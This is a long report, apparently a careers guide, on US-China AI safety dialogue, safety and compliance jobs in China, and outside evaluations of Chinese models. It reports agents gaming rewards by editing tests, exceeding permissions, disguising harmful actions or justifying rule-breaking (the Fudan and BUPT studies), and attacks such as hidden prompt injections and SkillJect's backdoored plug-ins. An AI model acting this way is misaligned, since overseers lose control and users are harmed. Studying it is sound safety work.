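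Siddiqui was a lead author of two 2025 papers on this question. The first, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), looks for subjects on which the two countries agree. It draws on 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, collected in April 2024 partly with the help of an earlier Concordia AI report. Bilingual researchers labelled 430 passages by type of risk and type of policy. Two authors then separately rated agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

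They found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable and that users should know how they work. Both sides also wanted to consult companies and experts, and to use AI itself to improve safety. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and on how to test for them. It was weak on privacy and legal liability.

Testing for chemical risks is one example of why the agreement on dangerous capabilities was called moderate. CAICT tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as a content violation, alongside gambling and pornography. The US government focused more on whether a model would give someone more help in building a weapon than an internet search would. Both sides in a dialogue could therefore say they test for chemical risks but mean quite different tests.

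The method is limited because the researchers didn't formally measure how consistently they marked passages, and because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that agreement on a subject doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss. Reliability is an example, since companies have commercial reasons to improve it anyway.

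In the second paper, Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint research might speed up AI development in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these questions to four areas of research. Their conclusions are reasoned judgements, not experimental findings.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Judgement |
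|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments or companies bend a standard to their advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or a shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or hides a backdoor in it | More difficult |
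| Evaluation | Joint tests of dangerous capabilities | Test methods help a rival improve its models | More difficult |

The danger in the last row is real. Testers try to get a model's best possible performance, because a weak result may only mean that they worded the prompt badly. They discovered, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" could greatly improve its answers, and some developers now build this instruction into their products. A joint benchmark on false or biased content is much less risky.

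Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, but Bucknall and colleagues consider such tests among the harder things to share. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by discussing which dangers to test for and what result should stop a release, but not how to get the best performance out of a model.

The second paper has 22 authors, all at Western institutions, so it can't show which risks Chinese researchers or officials would worry about. Several also work for organisations that hold dialogues, so they have an interest in finding some safe topics.

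### Has dialogue achieved anything?

Many of the statements have had no visible effect. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2023 the IDAIS scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the developers appears to have promised this. Signing a statement evidently doesn't commit the signatory's employer either. CAICT's head of AI research signed the 2025 warning that AI systems might escape human control, but four months later a CAICT report gave that risk a medium-to-low priority.

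Zhipu AI is a more encouraging example. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later the company joined an international safety pledge at the Seoul summit. He may have been willing to sign both anyway.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is perhaps the best evidence that unofficial talks have influence. In July 2025 Tsinghua CISS co-hosted Concordia AI's workshop, where experts from several continents discussed early warning and crises. In May 2026 CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, publicly proposed a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later the governments agreed to set up the channel.

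The timing fits, and the same institute was involved in both the workshop and the proposal. However, no public document shows that officials took the idea from either, and the Chatham House rule makes it hard to find out who said what. Officials could also have thought of a crisis hotline without a workshop, since Washington and Moscow agreed on one in 1963. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration became interested in AI safety because of the dangerous capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts may have helped to shape the proposal, but Mythos better explains why Washington wanted to talk.

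The IDAIS meeting in London took place from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its statement warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In May, Bessent described a similar aim for the official talks. Mythos had already made the danger obvious to both groups, so the similarity is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the talks.

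### Will Beijing negotiate in good faith?

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI talks with China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing sees such talks mainly as a way to get technology. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI models. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that China has a poor record on arms control, and that no one could verify an agreement that limited its AI.

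He accepts that both countries want to stop a terrorist from using AI to make a biological weapon, and that talks might build useful relationships. But he would limit the talks to safety while tightening export controls to extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that a weaker China would have more reason to accept limits and keep to them.

Gewirtz worked in the same administration but remembers China's attitude differently. McGuire writes that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, while Gewirtz says it was unreceptive at first. It is odd that Chinese leaders needed persuading if they really saw the talks as a route to American technology. Complaints about chip controls are also weak evidence of bad faith, since governments regularly bring their grievances to talks on other subjects.

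Supporters of dialogue can point to official Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including Xi Jinping's call in July for measures against loss of control. These statements don't address McGuire's doubt that China would keep its promises.

Bucknall and colleagues have a better reply to his point about verification. If nobody can yet check an agreement, researchers from both countries could work on ways to do so, and each side would have more reason to trust a method it had helped build. The Venice meeting of IDAIS also called for more funding for this research. The research may still fail, and a partner could try to build a way to cheat into the method. Open development, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

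McGuire's critics can also cite an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This made both countries safer without revealing how to build a better bomb. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar argument about AI on ChinaTalk. He says Chinese developers' tests for the most serious risks are far behind American developers' tests, partly because the Chinese companies are busy meeting government requirements. Chinese models can harm people elsewhere, so Americans would benefit if those tests improved.

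The agreements reached since McGuire wrote fit his view fairly well. An incident channel doesn't slow China's AI development, so Beijing gave up little by accepting it. He also called nuclear weapons "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would forgo the advantages of AI. The military understanding that Bessent reported in November would count against that claim if Beijing confirmed it.

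Unofficial talks don't depend on good faith the way a treaty does. A definition of an AI incident is useful even if one side agreed to it for selfish reasons, and the experts who wrote it can meet again when their governments aren't speaking. Organisers should worry more about leaks. Engineers are best able to judge whether a test method is safe to share, so a team made up mostly of China specialists and event planners will have to bring some in before it invites anyone to discuss dangerous capabilities.

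## Which AI safety and governance jobs exist inside China?

Most AI safety work inside China probably consists of getting products approved. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), each of which someone had to prepare. Far fewer people research whether a model might deceive its users or help build a weapon. Most of these researchers work for AI developers, universities or state laboratories. State-linked think tanks also hire people to write reports and draft standards.

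### Compliance and policy posts at companies

A compliance officer prepares the documents that the CAC wants to see, which, according to ChinaTalk, include a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Colleagues then test the model with thousands of questions to check that it refuses what it should and still answers ordinary requests. The Wall Street Journal, which ChinaTalk cites, reported banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, far more than the national standard requires. Many of the questions are about politics, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

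Small companies can pay someone else to do the filing. For the ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino posed as a student start-up and contacted vendors on the shopping site Taobao. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, with a full refund if the CAC rejected them. Jobs at these vendors are closer to paralegal work than to research.

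Specialist firms do more technical work. RealAI, a start-up with links to Tsinghua University, tests how well models withstand attacks and publishes safety research. BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment" and help with legal compliance. Z.ai has said it uses the internet company NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An institution can also pay an outside centre to do the review. CAICT is considering opening such a centre and plans standards on the skills reviewers need. The rules could create jobs for people trained in law or ethics, though a company could instead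 add the reviews to a lawyer's existing duties.

A separate rule on companion chatbots took effect in July. Providers must offer different modes for different age groups, and must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact when, for example, a user talks about suicide. Someone at each company has to decide when a conversation has become dangerous and what the chatbot should do next, which is similar to the work of safety teams in other countries.

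Policy staff deal mainly with people outside the company. 80,000 Hours points to the research institutes of Tencent and Alibaba, which study regulation and present their company's views to officials and the public. DeepSeek has advertised for an "AGI Legal Counsel", a compliance job for a lawyer with some technical knowledge. If a company has no policy team, 80,000 Hours suggests looking for a job in government relations, strategy or the chief executive's office and raising safety concerns from there.

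### Safety research at the developers

ByteDance has made the clearest recent commitment. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment & Preparedness department and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yan Lin runs the department and reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* adds that the department absorbed Seed's Responsible AI team and part of its chat team. Chinese developers have mostly left safety to company-wide compliance staff, and press reports describe Seed as the first Chinese frontier laboratory to give it a separate department.

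The ByteDance advertisement is mainly looking for people who can train agents. An agent that can run code may do something nobody authorised because it gets the task done. Researchers therefore build practice environments and set rewards so that the agent learns to check its permissions and to stop when it should. The advertisement also covers these tasks:

- testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
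- automated red-teaming
- looking for warning signs in a model's written reasoning and internal activity
- reproducing failures from real use to find out what caused them

凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) adds that the department will write rules for how models should behave.

Applicants need Python, a machine-learning library such as PyTorch, good statistical skills and deep practical experience in at least one relevant area, such as evaluation or training agents. The advertisement lists no degree requirement, and publications are an advantage but not required. The American version lists a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000, which is a poor guide to pay in Beijing or Shanghai.

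ByteDance Seed is recruiting interns and 2027 graduates through its general schemes to work on its main models. In 2025 its Top Seed scheme looked for about 30 new PhDs from any discipline, according to 环球网's *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*. One recruit from the previous year had already led the creation of a public test of how well AI repairs code, so junior staff can get substantial projects, though not all of these concern safety.

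Applicants could easily confuse the new department with another one. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, that finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. According to KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, one of the unit's predecessor teams began with about 100 people, including data engineers, buyers and compliance staff.

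Seed's data team also hires in Singapore. ByteDance accepts *Model Safety Analyst* applicants with degrees in law, journalism, international relations and regional studies as well as computer science, and warns that the analyst may see harmful material. It asks *Model Red-teaming Analyst* applicants for project management skills and a basic understanding of large models. These are among the few safety jobs at a Chinese developer that suit someone without an engineering degree.

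At other developers, people who do safety work may not have "safety" in their job titles. In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking in agents, such as a coding agent getting a high score by changing the tests its program is supposed to pass. The engineers who train the model probably do the work of preventing this, since an agent that cheats on its tests is also a worse product.

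Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, which the newsletter covered in September. A staged release lets a developer look for problems before more people can use the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so staff who test the model between stages have real influence only if they can delay the next stage.

### University and state laboratories

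80,000 Hours lists Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab and Tsinghua's Foundations of Machine Learning Lab among the groups early-career safety researchers should consider. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Quanshi Zhang's group works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence combines technical research with international exchanges, but it is on the US Entity List, which could limit later work with American partners.

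The Shanghai AI Laboratory does several kinds of safety work. Fu Jie has a project there on AI whose behaviour can be formally verified. Other researchers at the laboratory built AgentDoG, a monitor that flags unsafe behaviour by an AI agent and identifies where the risk came from and how the agent failed. They released it in three sizes, with a test set of 500 agent interactions checked by people.

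One example of the research is Fudan University's AutoControl Arena, which tests whether AI agents would misbehave at work. Such a test needs a simulated workplace with files, databases and colleagues. Building one by hand is slow. A language model can invent one quickly but may lose track of details, such as whether the agent has already deleted a file. AutoControl Arena therefore uses ordinary Python code for whatever has to stay consistent, such as which files exist, and a language model for the rest, such as what a manager says to the agent.

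AI Safety in China reports that in the tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. The team formed around Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan, so a doctoral student who joined it would work under an established professor. 80,000 Hours notes that senior academics have much more freedom to choose their subjects and can start safety projects at laboratories that have none.

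The same issue of the newsletter describes a study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, in which researchers gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only through malicious action. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, but it replaced deception with open rule-breaking, which the models tried to justify. This seems to conflict with the Fudan finding that stronger agents conceal more. The two teams used different tests, and both relied on invented situations, so neither result shows how often agents would behave this way in a real office. A doctoral student could write a useful thesis on why the results differ.

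### The size of the field and its funding

Concordia AI's database of Chinese technical safety papers has more than 700 entries from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year and found that 11 groups wrote a large share of them. The field has probably grown, though the two counts may define a safety paper differently. Neither count shows how many jobs exist, because one person can write several papers and many authors work mainly on other subjects.

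In spring 2026, Concordia AI announced seven new staff for research, events, safety testing and other work, according to AI Safety in China. That is a large intake for a specialist organisation, but small compared with the industry that has grown up around CAC filings.

Companies pay for most compliance work because they can't launch without it. Some local governments offset part of the cost with grants or subsidised computing power, sometimes worth millions of yuan. Firms can apply once their models have passed the CAC's review, though ChinaTalk warns that a successful filing doesn't guarantee support. ByteDance says its new department will get computing power comparable to its frontier-model teams'. If it does, that access will matter more to a researcher than a slightly higher salary.

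Claims about the size of the market need checking. BotSmart says China's AI safety market was worth over 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing by 22.3% a year, but growth between those two figures would be about 28% a year. BotSmart also sells AI safety services, and most of what it counts is probably not research on frontier risks. In the West, philanthropists fund much of the deeper safety research, but most researchers in China will need a salary from a company, a university or the state. Someone looking for grants could start with Concordia AI's October 2026 issue, which covered AI safety funding, and its annual report from July.

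### State-linked think tanks

Researchers at state-linked institutes write partly for the public and partly for officials. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. At Tsinghua, the dean of the Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee that the science ministry set up. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also serves on a governance committee of that ministry. The arguments in a junior researcher's memo can therefore reach officials if the director likes them and raises them in such a committee. Institutes also send officials non-public reports, known as *neican* (内参), so a researcher may be unable to show influential work to a future employer.

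The route for standards is easier to follow. In early 2026, many people in China were installing OpenClaw, an AI agent, and several government agencies warned about its security. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a flaw in OpenClaw and published it with a fix. TC260, the standards committee, drafted guidance on how to install, use and remove the software. It also published a 90-page report that listed 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

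In March, TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates IT security. Many of the people who discuss a draft therefore work for the bodies that will use it. A CAICT researcher might draft a clause, defend it against objections from company engineers, and later test models against it. Concordia AI, which is not a state body, has also joined WG9.

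An idea can enter an official framework long before anyone acts on it. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. Junior staff also do more routine writing. For example, two research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance wrote *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) to explain the report's new edition to the centre's readers.

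Most of these jobs go to Chinese citizens, although 80,000 Hours finds that formal citizenship rules are rare. The institutes that hire for them often work directly with a particular government department, which has reasons to prefer citizens to work on unpublished drafts and internal advice. The strongest candidates have degrees from universities such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin. The institutes usually prefer an undergraduate degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy also helps.

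### Jobs for foreigners, and the K visa

China launched the K visa in October 2025 to give foreign scientists and engineers longer stays and more flexible work there. A year later, there is little public evidence that it has brought many foreigners into AI safety jobs. It is most likely to help machine-learning researchers whom a company or university already wants to hire. It doesn't make up for poor Chinese-language skills or give foreigners access to the drafts of a ministry's think tank. Foreign scientists who have worked in China also say that fitting into the local culture is hard.

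The chances in the table are rough estimates based on what each kind of job requires.

| Job in China | What matters most | A foreigner's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a developer | A strong record in machine learning; usually good Chinese | Fair |
| University or state laboratory | Publications and a professor who wants the applicant | Fair |
| Dialogue and English-language analysis, as at Concordia AI | Good Chinese and English; knowledge of AI safety | Good, but there are few posts |
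| CAC filings and content tests | Near-native Chinese and a sense of what is politically sensitive | Poor |
| State-linked think tank | A leading Chinese university and the trust of officials | Poor |

Someone who can't live in China may still find a job with a Chinese developer abroad. Bloomberg Government's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (February 2026) counted nearly 100 US openings at ByteDance's Seed, though most were probably not safety jobs.

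### Does joining a developer do more harm than good?

Safety researchers can make powerful AI arrive sooner. ByteDance's recruitment notice describes safety as a core capability that determines whether models can be used at scale. A company can sell an agent to more customers if the agent doesn't cheat or exceed its permissions. Someone who joins ByteDance to reduce risk may therefore help it release stronger agents earlier and put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

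How serious this is depends on what the company would otherwise do. Fixing an unsafe agent speeds up its release if the company would have held it back, but if the company would have sold it anyway, the researcher has made a product safer for the people who use it. Competition among Chinese developers makes a company more likely to sell an ordinary product anyway. Holding back is more plausible for a model that clearly helps with cyberattacks, since Z.ai has already released one model in stages. If the company could easily hire someone equally good, a newcomer makes less difference, for better or worse.

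There is little evidence that insiders improve safety practices. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that, in its own tests, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. Safety teams may have improved the misuse safeguards, but pressure from customers and regulators would explain the improvement equally well.

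Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for apparently not testing the safety of its V3.2 model before release. DeepSeek has since worked on reward hacking, which is progress but also makes its agents more useful. Insiders probably find it easier to win support for safety work that also improves the product than for tests that might delay a launch.

The objection about censorship is stronger for some jobs than for others. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. These requirements visibly affect models. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025 was the most strictly controlled model the company had produced up to then. A compliance officer who adds political terms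 to a blocklist is taking part in censorship, however useful the rest of the job may be. Saying that someone else would do it is a poor excuse, because it implies that the officer isn't improving anything either.

Research is harder to judge because the same tool can have several uses. A monitor that reads users' messages and the model's reasoning could catch a person planning an attack or one criticising the government. Defences against hidden malicious instructions are harder to turn against users. State bodies raise the same problem, since a police research institute helps to lead the group that writes AI safety standards. In academia, the SkillJect study hid malicious code in plug-ins for coding agents, and the attack worked 95% of the time. Publishing the study helps people defend against such attacks, but it also helps others carry them out.

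The case for joining a developer is strongest for a skilled researcher who works on dangerous capabilities or the control of agents, publishes methods that others can use, and belongs to a team that can delay a release. The case is much weaker for taking a general job in model development in the hope of changing the company's culture later. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends safety research at Chinese companies only under leaders who already care about the risks, because attitudes inside a company are hard to change.

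### What to check before joining

A candidate should start by reading the company's latest technical report. If it describes tests for cyberattacks, biological misuse or deception, someone there has at least run such tests. If it gives only scores for mathematics and coding, the candidate should ask in the interview what other tests the team ran and who saw the results. A certificate from CAICT is weaker evidence because companies choose whether to take part.

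It also helps to ask about the last release the safety team changed or delayed. A good answer would name the problem, who made the decision and how long any delay lasted. If the company has never delayed a release, the candidate can ask who would have the authority to do so. ByteDance's department reports directly to the head of Seed, which should make it easier to raise a problem but doesn't show that he would act on it.

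A candidate can tell little from a job title about how much censorship the work involves, but can ask who prepares the CAC filing and whether researchers have to help before a launch. Researchers who do may spend weeks on political test questions. The candidate should also ask about the right to publish and check whether the employer is on a US trade blacklist, as Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are.

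An applicant to ByteDance could test any promises about resources by asking how much computing power the safety researchers used last month and which outside organisation tests their models. The department is new and may not have good answers yet, but people from the old Responsible AI team could at least say what happened when they raised a problem before October 2026.

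## Which technical and company jobs outside China deal with Chinese AI?

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so engineers outside China can test them without asking the developer. Government testing bodies, non-profits and companies employ people to do this. Other specialists estimate how much computing power Chinese developers have, or investigate Chinese misuse of American models. In most of these jobs, China is one of several subjects.

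### How an outside evaluation works

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, dated its report on the model 8 July. According to the report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. This keeps private test questions away from the developer, but Z.ai's paying customers may see different behaviour than CAISI did, since a hosted service can add filters.

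A downloaded model can do badly because someone has set it up wrong. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, as Z.ai seemed to do for its users, and followed Z.ai's recommended settings. The testers then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, which suggested that their setup was sound. The mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when they left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Choosing the tests is harder, because everyone can compare results on a public test, but its questions may have ended up in a model's training data. CAISI therefore also uses PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

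CAISI combines such results with a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, so a single score can hide the fact that a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking.

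### Refusals and security

Testers have to decide which safeguards to leave on. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters off to measure what the models could do, then with the filters on to measure what the public could get from the models. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 because someone running the weights on their own hardware wouldn't add any.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A tester who ran only the first test would have thought the model much safer than it was. Even good results on both tests would be little evidence of safety against a determined attacker, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. UK AISI didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro, which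 occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

Companies that build products on Chinese models need to test whether a stranger can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, found that the R1-0528 model was 12 times more likely than American models to follow such instructions, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. A year later, none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than American closed models to attacks that CAISI designed for each model. Security reviewers therefore can't rely on last year's report or assume that all Chinese models are equally vulnerable.

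### Measuring censorship

To test a model for censorship, researchers start by asking it questions in more than one language. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 questions from Chinese-language news and put each to DeepSeek's R1 and an OpenAI model in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, which gave them 7,200 answers to assess.

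The language of the prompts can greatly change how censored a model appears. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have called the model nearly uncensored. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, reports that three Chinese chatbots given over 100 prompts answered almost the same way in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Part of the difference is probably that CAISI evaluates open-weight models using the downloaded weights, whereas a finished chatbot may have filters that work in every language.

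An official slant in a fluent answer is harder to spot than a refusal. China Media Project argues that coders who look only for missing information overlook the Party's wider aim of "guiding public opinion" (舆论导向), which includes supplying an approved account of events. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered sensitive questions with set phrases such as "community of shared destiny for mankind", which someone who reads the Chinese press would recognise as an official slogan. In tests for *Guided Intelligence*, a study from the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant.

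Western developers also need Chinese-language testers for their own models. Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Fortune* research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found evidence that Chinese state media gets into AI models' training data and can influence their answers about China.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

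In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Evaluators' estimates also differ, but by less. Besides CAISI's, the main estimates come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and whose *Open-weight models* page lists its newer findings.

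| Estimate | Model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | A general index of many tests | 4 months on average |
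| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | A cyber index | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek's published results, on tests it chose itself, put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, so it can't have dropped the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Its private tests are also harder to train for. These precautions make CAISI's longer estimate more credible, even though CAISI is part of a government competing with China.

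Gaps are also larger on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. In a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks its setup slightly underrates open-weight models, since its staff didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

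Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag of open models behind closed ones, not of Chinese models behind American ones, though the leading open models are mostly Chinese. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April, but its plausible range of 148 to 159 overlaps with GPT-5.5's. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag behind the industry can therefore equal eight months of one company's progress.

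A lag in months also measures only how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, so it doesn't show when they will reach the next one. On another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both.

### Risk without the race

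The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants analysts to concentrate on what Chinese systems can do instead of how far behind they are. Kimi K3 is a good example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never took full control of a target through any of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best American models succeeded on 20 of them on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

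Price also matters, because defenders have to prepare for attackers who use cheap Chinese models, even if a better American model exists. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

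Concordia AI takes this approach on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform monitors models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026 and reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform's indices don't measure how far some models lag behind others, so they can't settle the argument between CAISI and Epoch AI. A model can be six months behind and still be riskier than its rivals if its safeguards are worse. GLM-5.2, for instance, answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested.

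CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, possibly because officials had reportedly paused its publications in June. The joint Kimi K3 assessment took a week and was only preliminary. Meeting the deadline would require engineers on call and nearly automatic tests. This would create jobs but leave little time to notice a faulty setup or write new questions.

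### Chips and computing power

Analysts who estimate Chinese chip production first multiply the number of silicon wafers a factory processes by the number of chips that fit on each wafer and by the yield, which is the share of chips that work. In an invented example, a manufacturer processes 10,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 chips, and 40% of the chips work. That makes 240,000 working chips, or 120,000 processors if each processor combines two. A yield of 20% would give 60,000 processors, and 60% would give 180,000. Yields are usually secret, so estimates should have a wide range. Analysts then check whether the manufacturer can get enough high-speed memory to finish that many processors, and how each processor compares with an Nvidia chip.

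Rented computing power is harder to see. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026, US licence rules already covered shipments of advanced chips to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to close the rental route through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 units each.

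Take a Singaporean firm that rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. Neither site reaches the limit alone. An analyst would need to find out:

- whether the two sites share work, in which case they count together and come to 14.4 million units
- who ultimately owns the firm, or whether it trains models for a Chinese company
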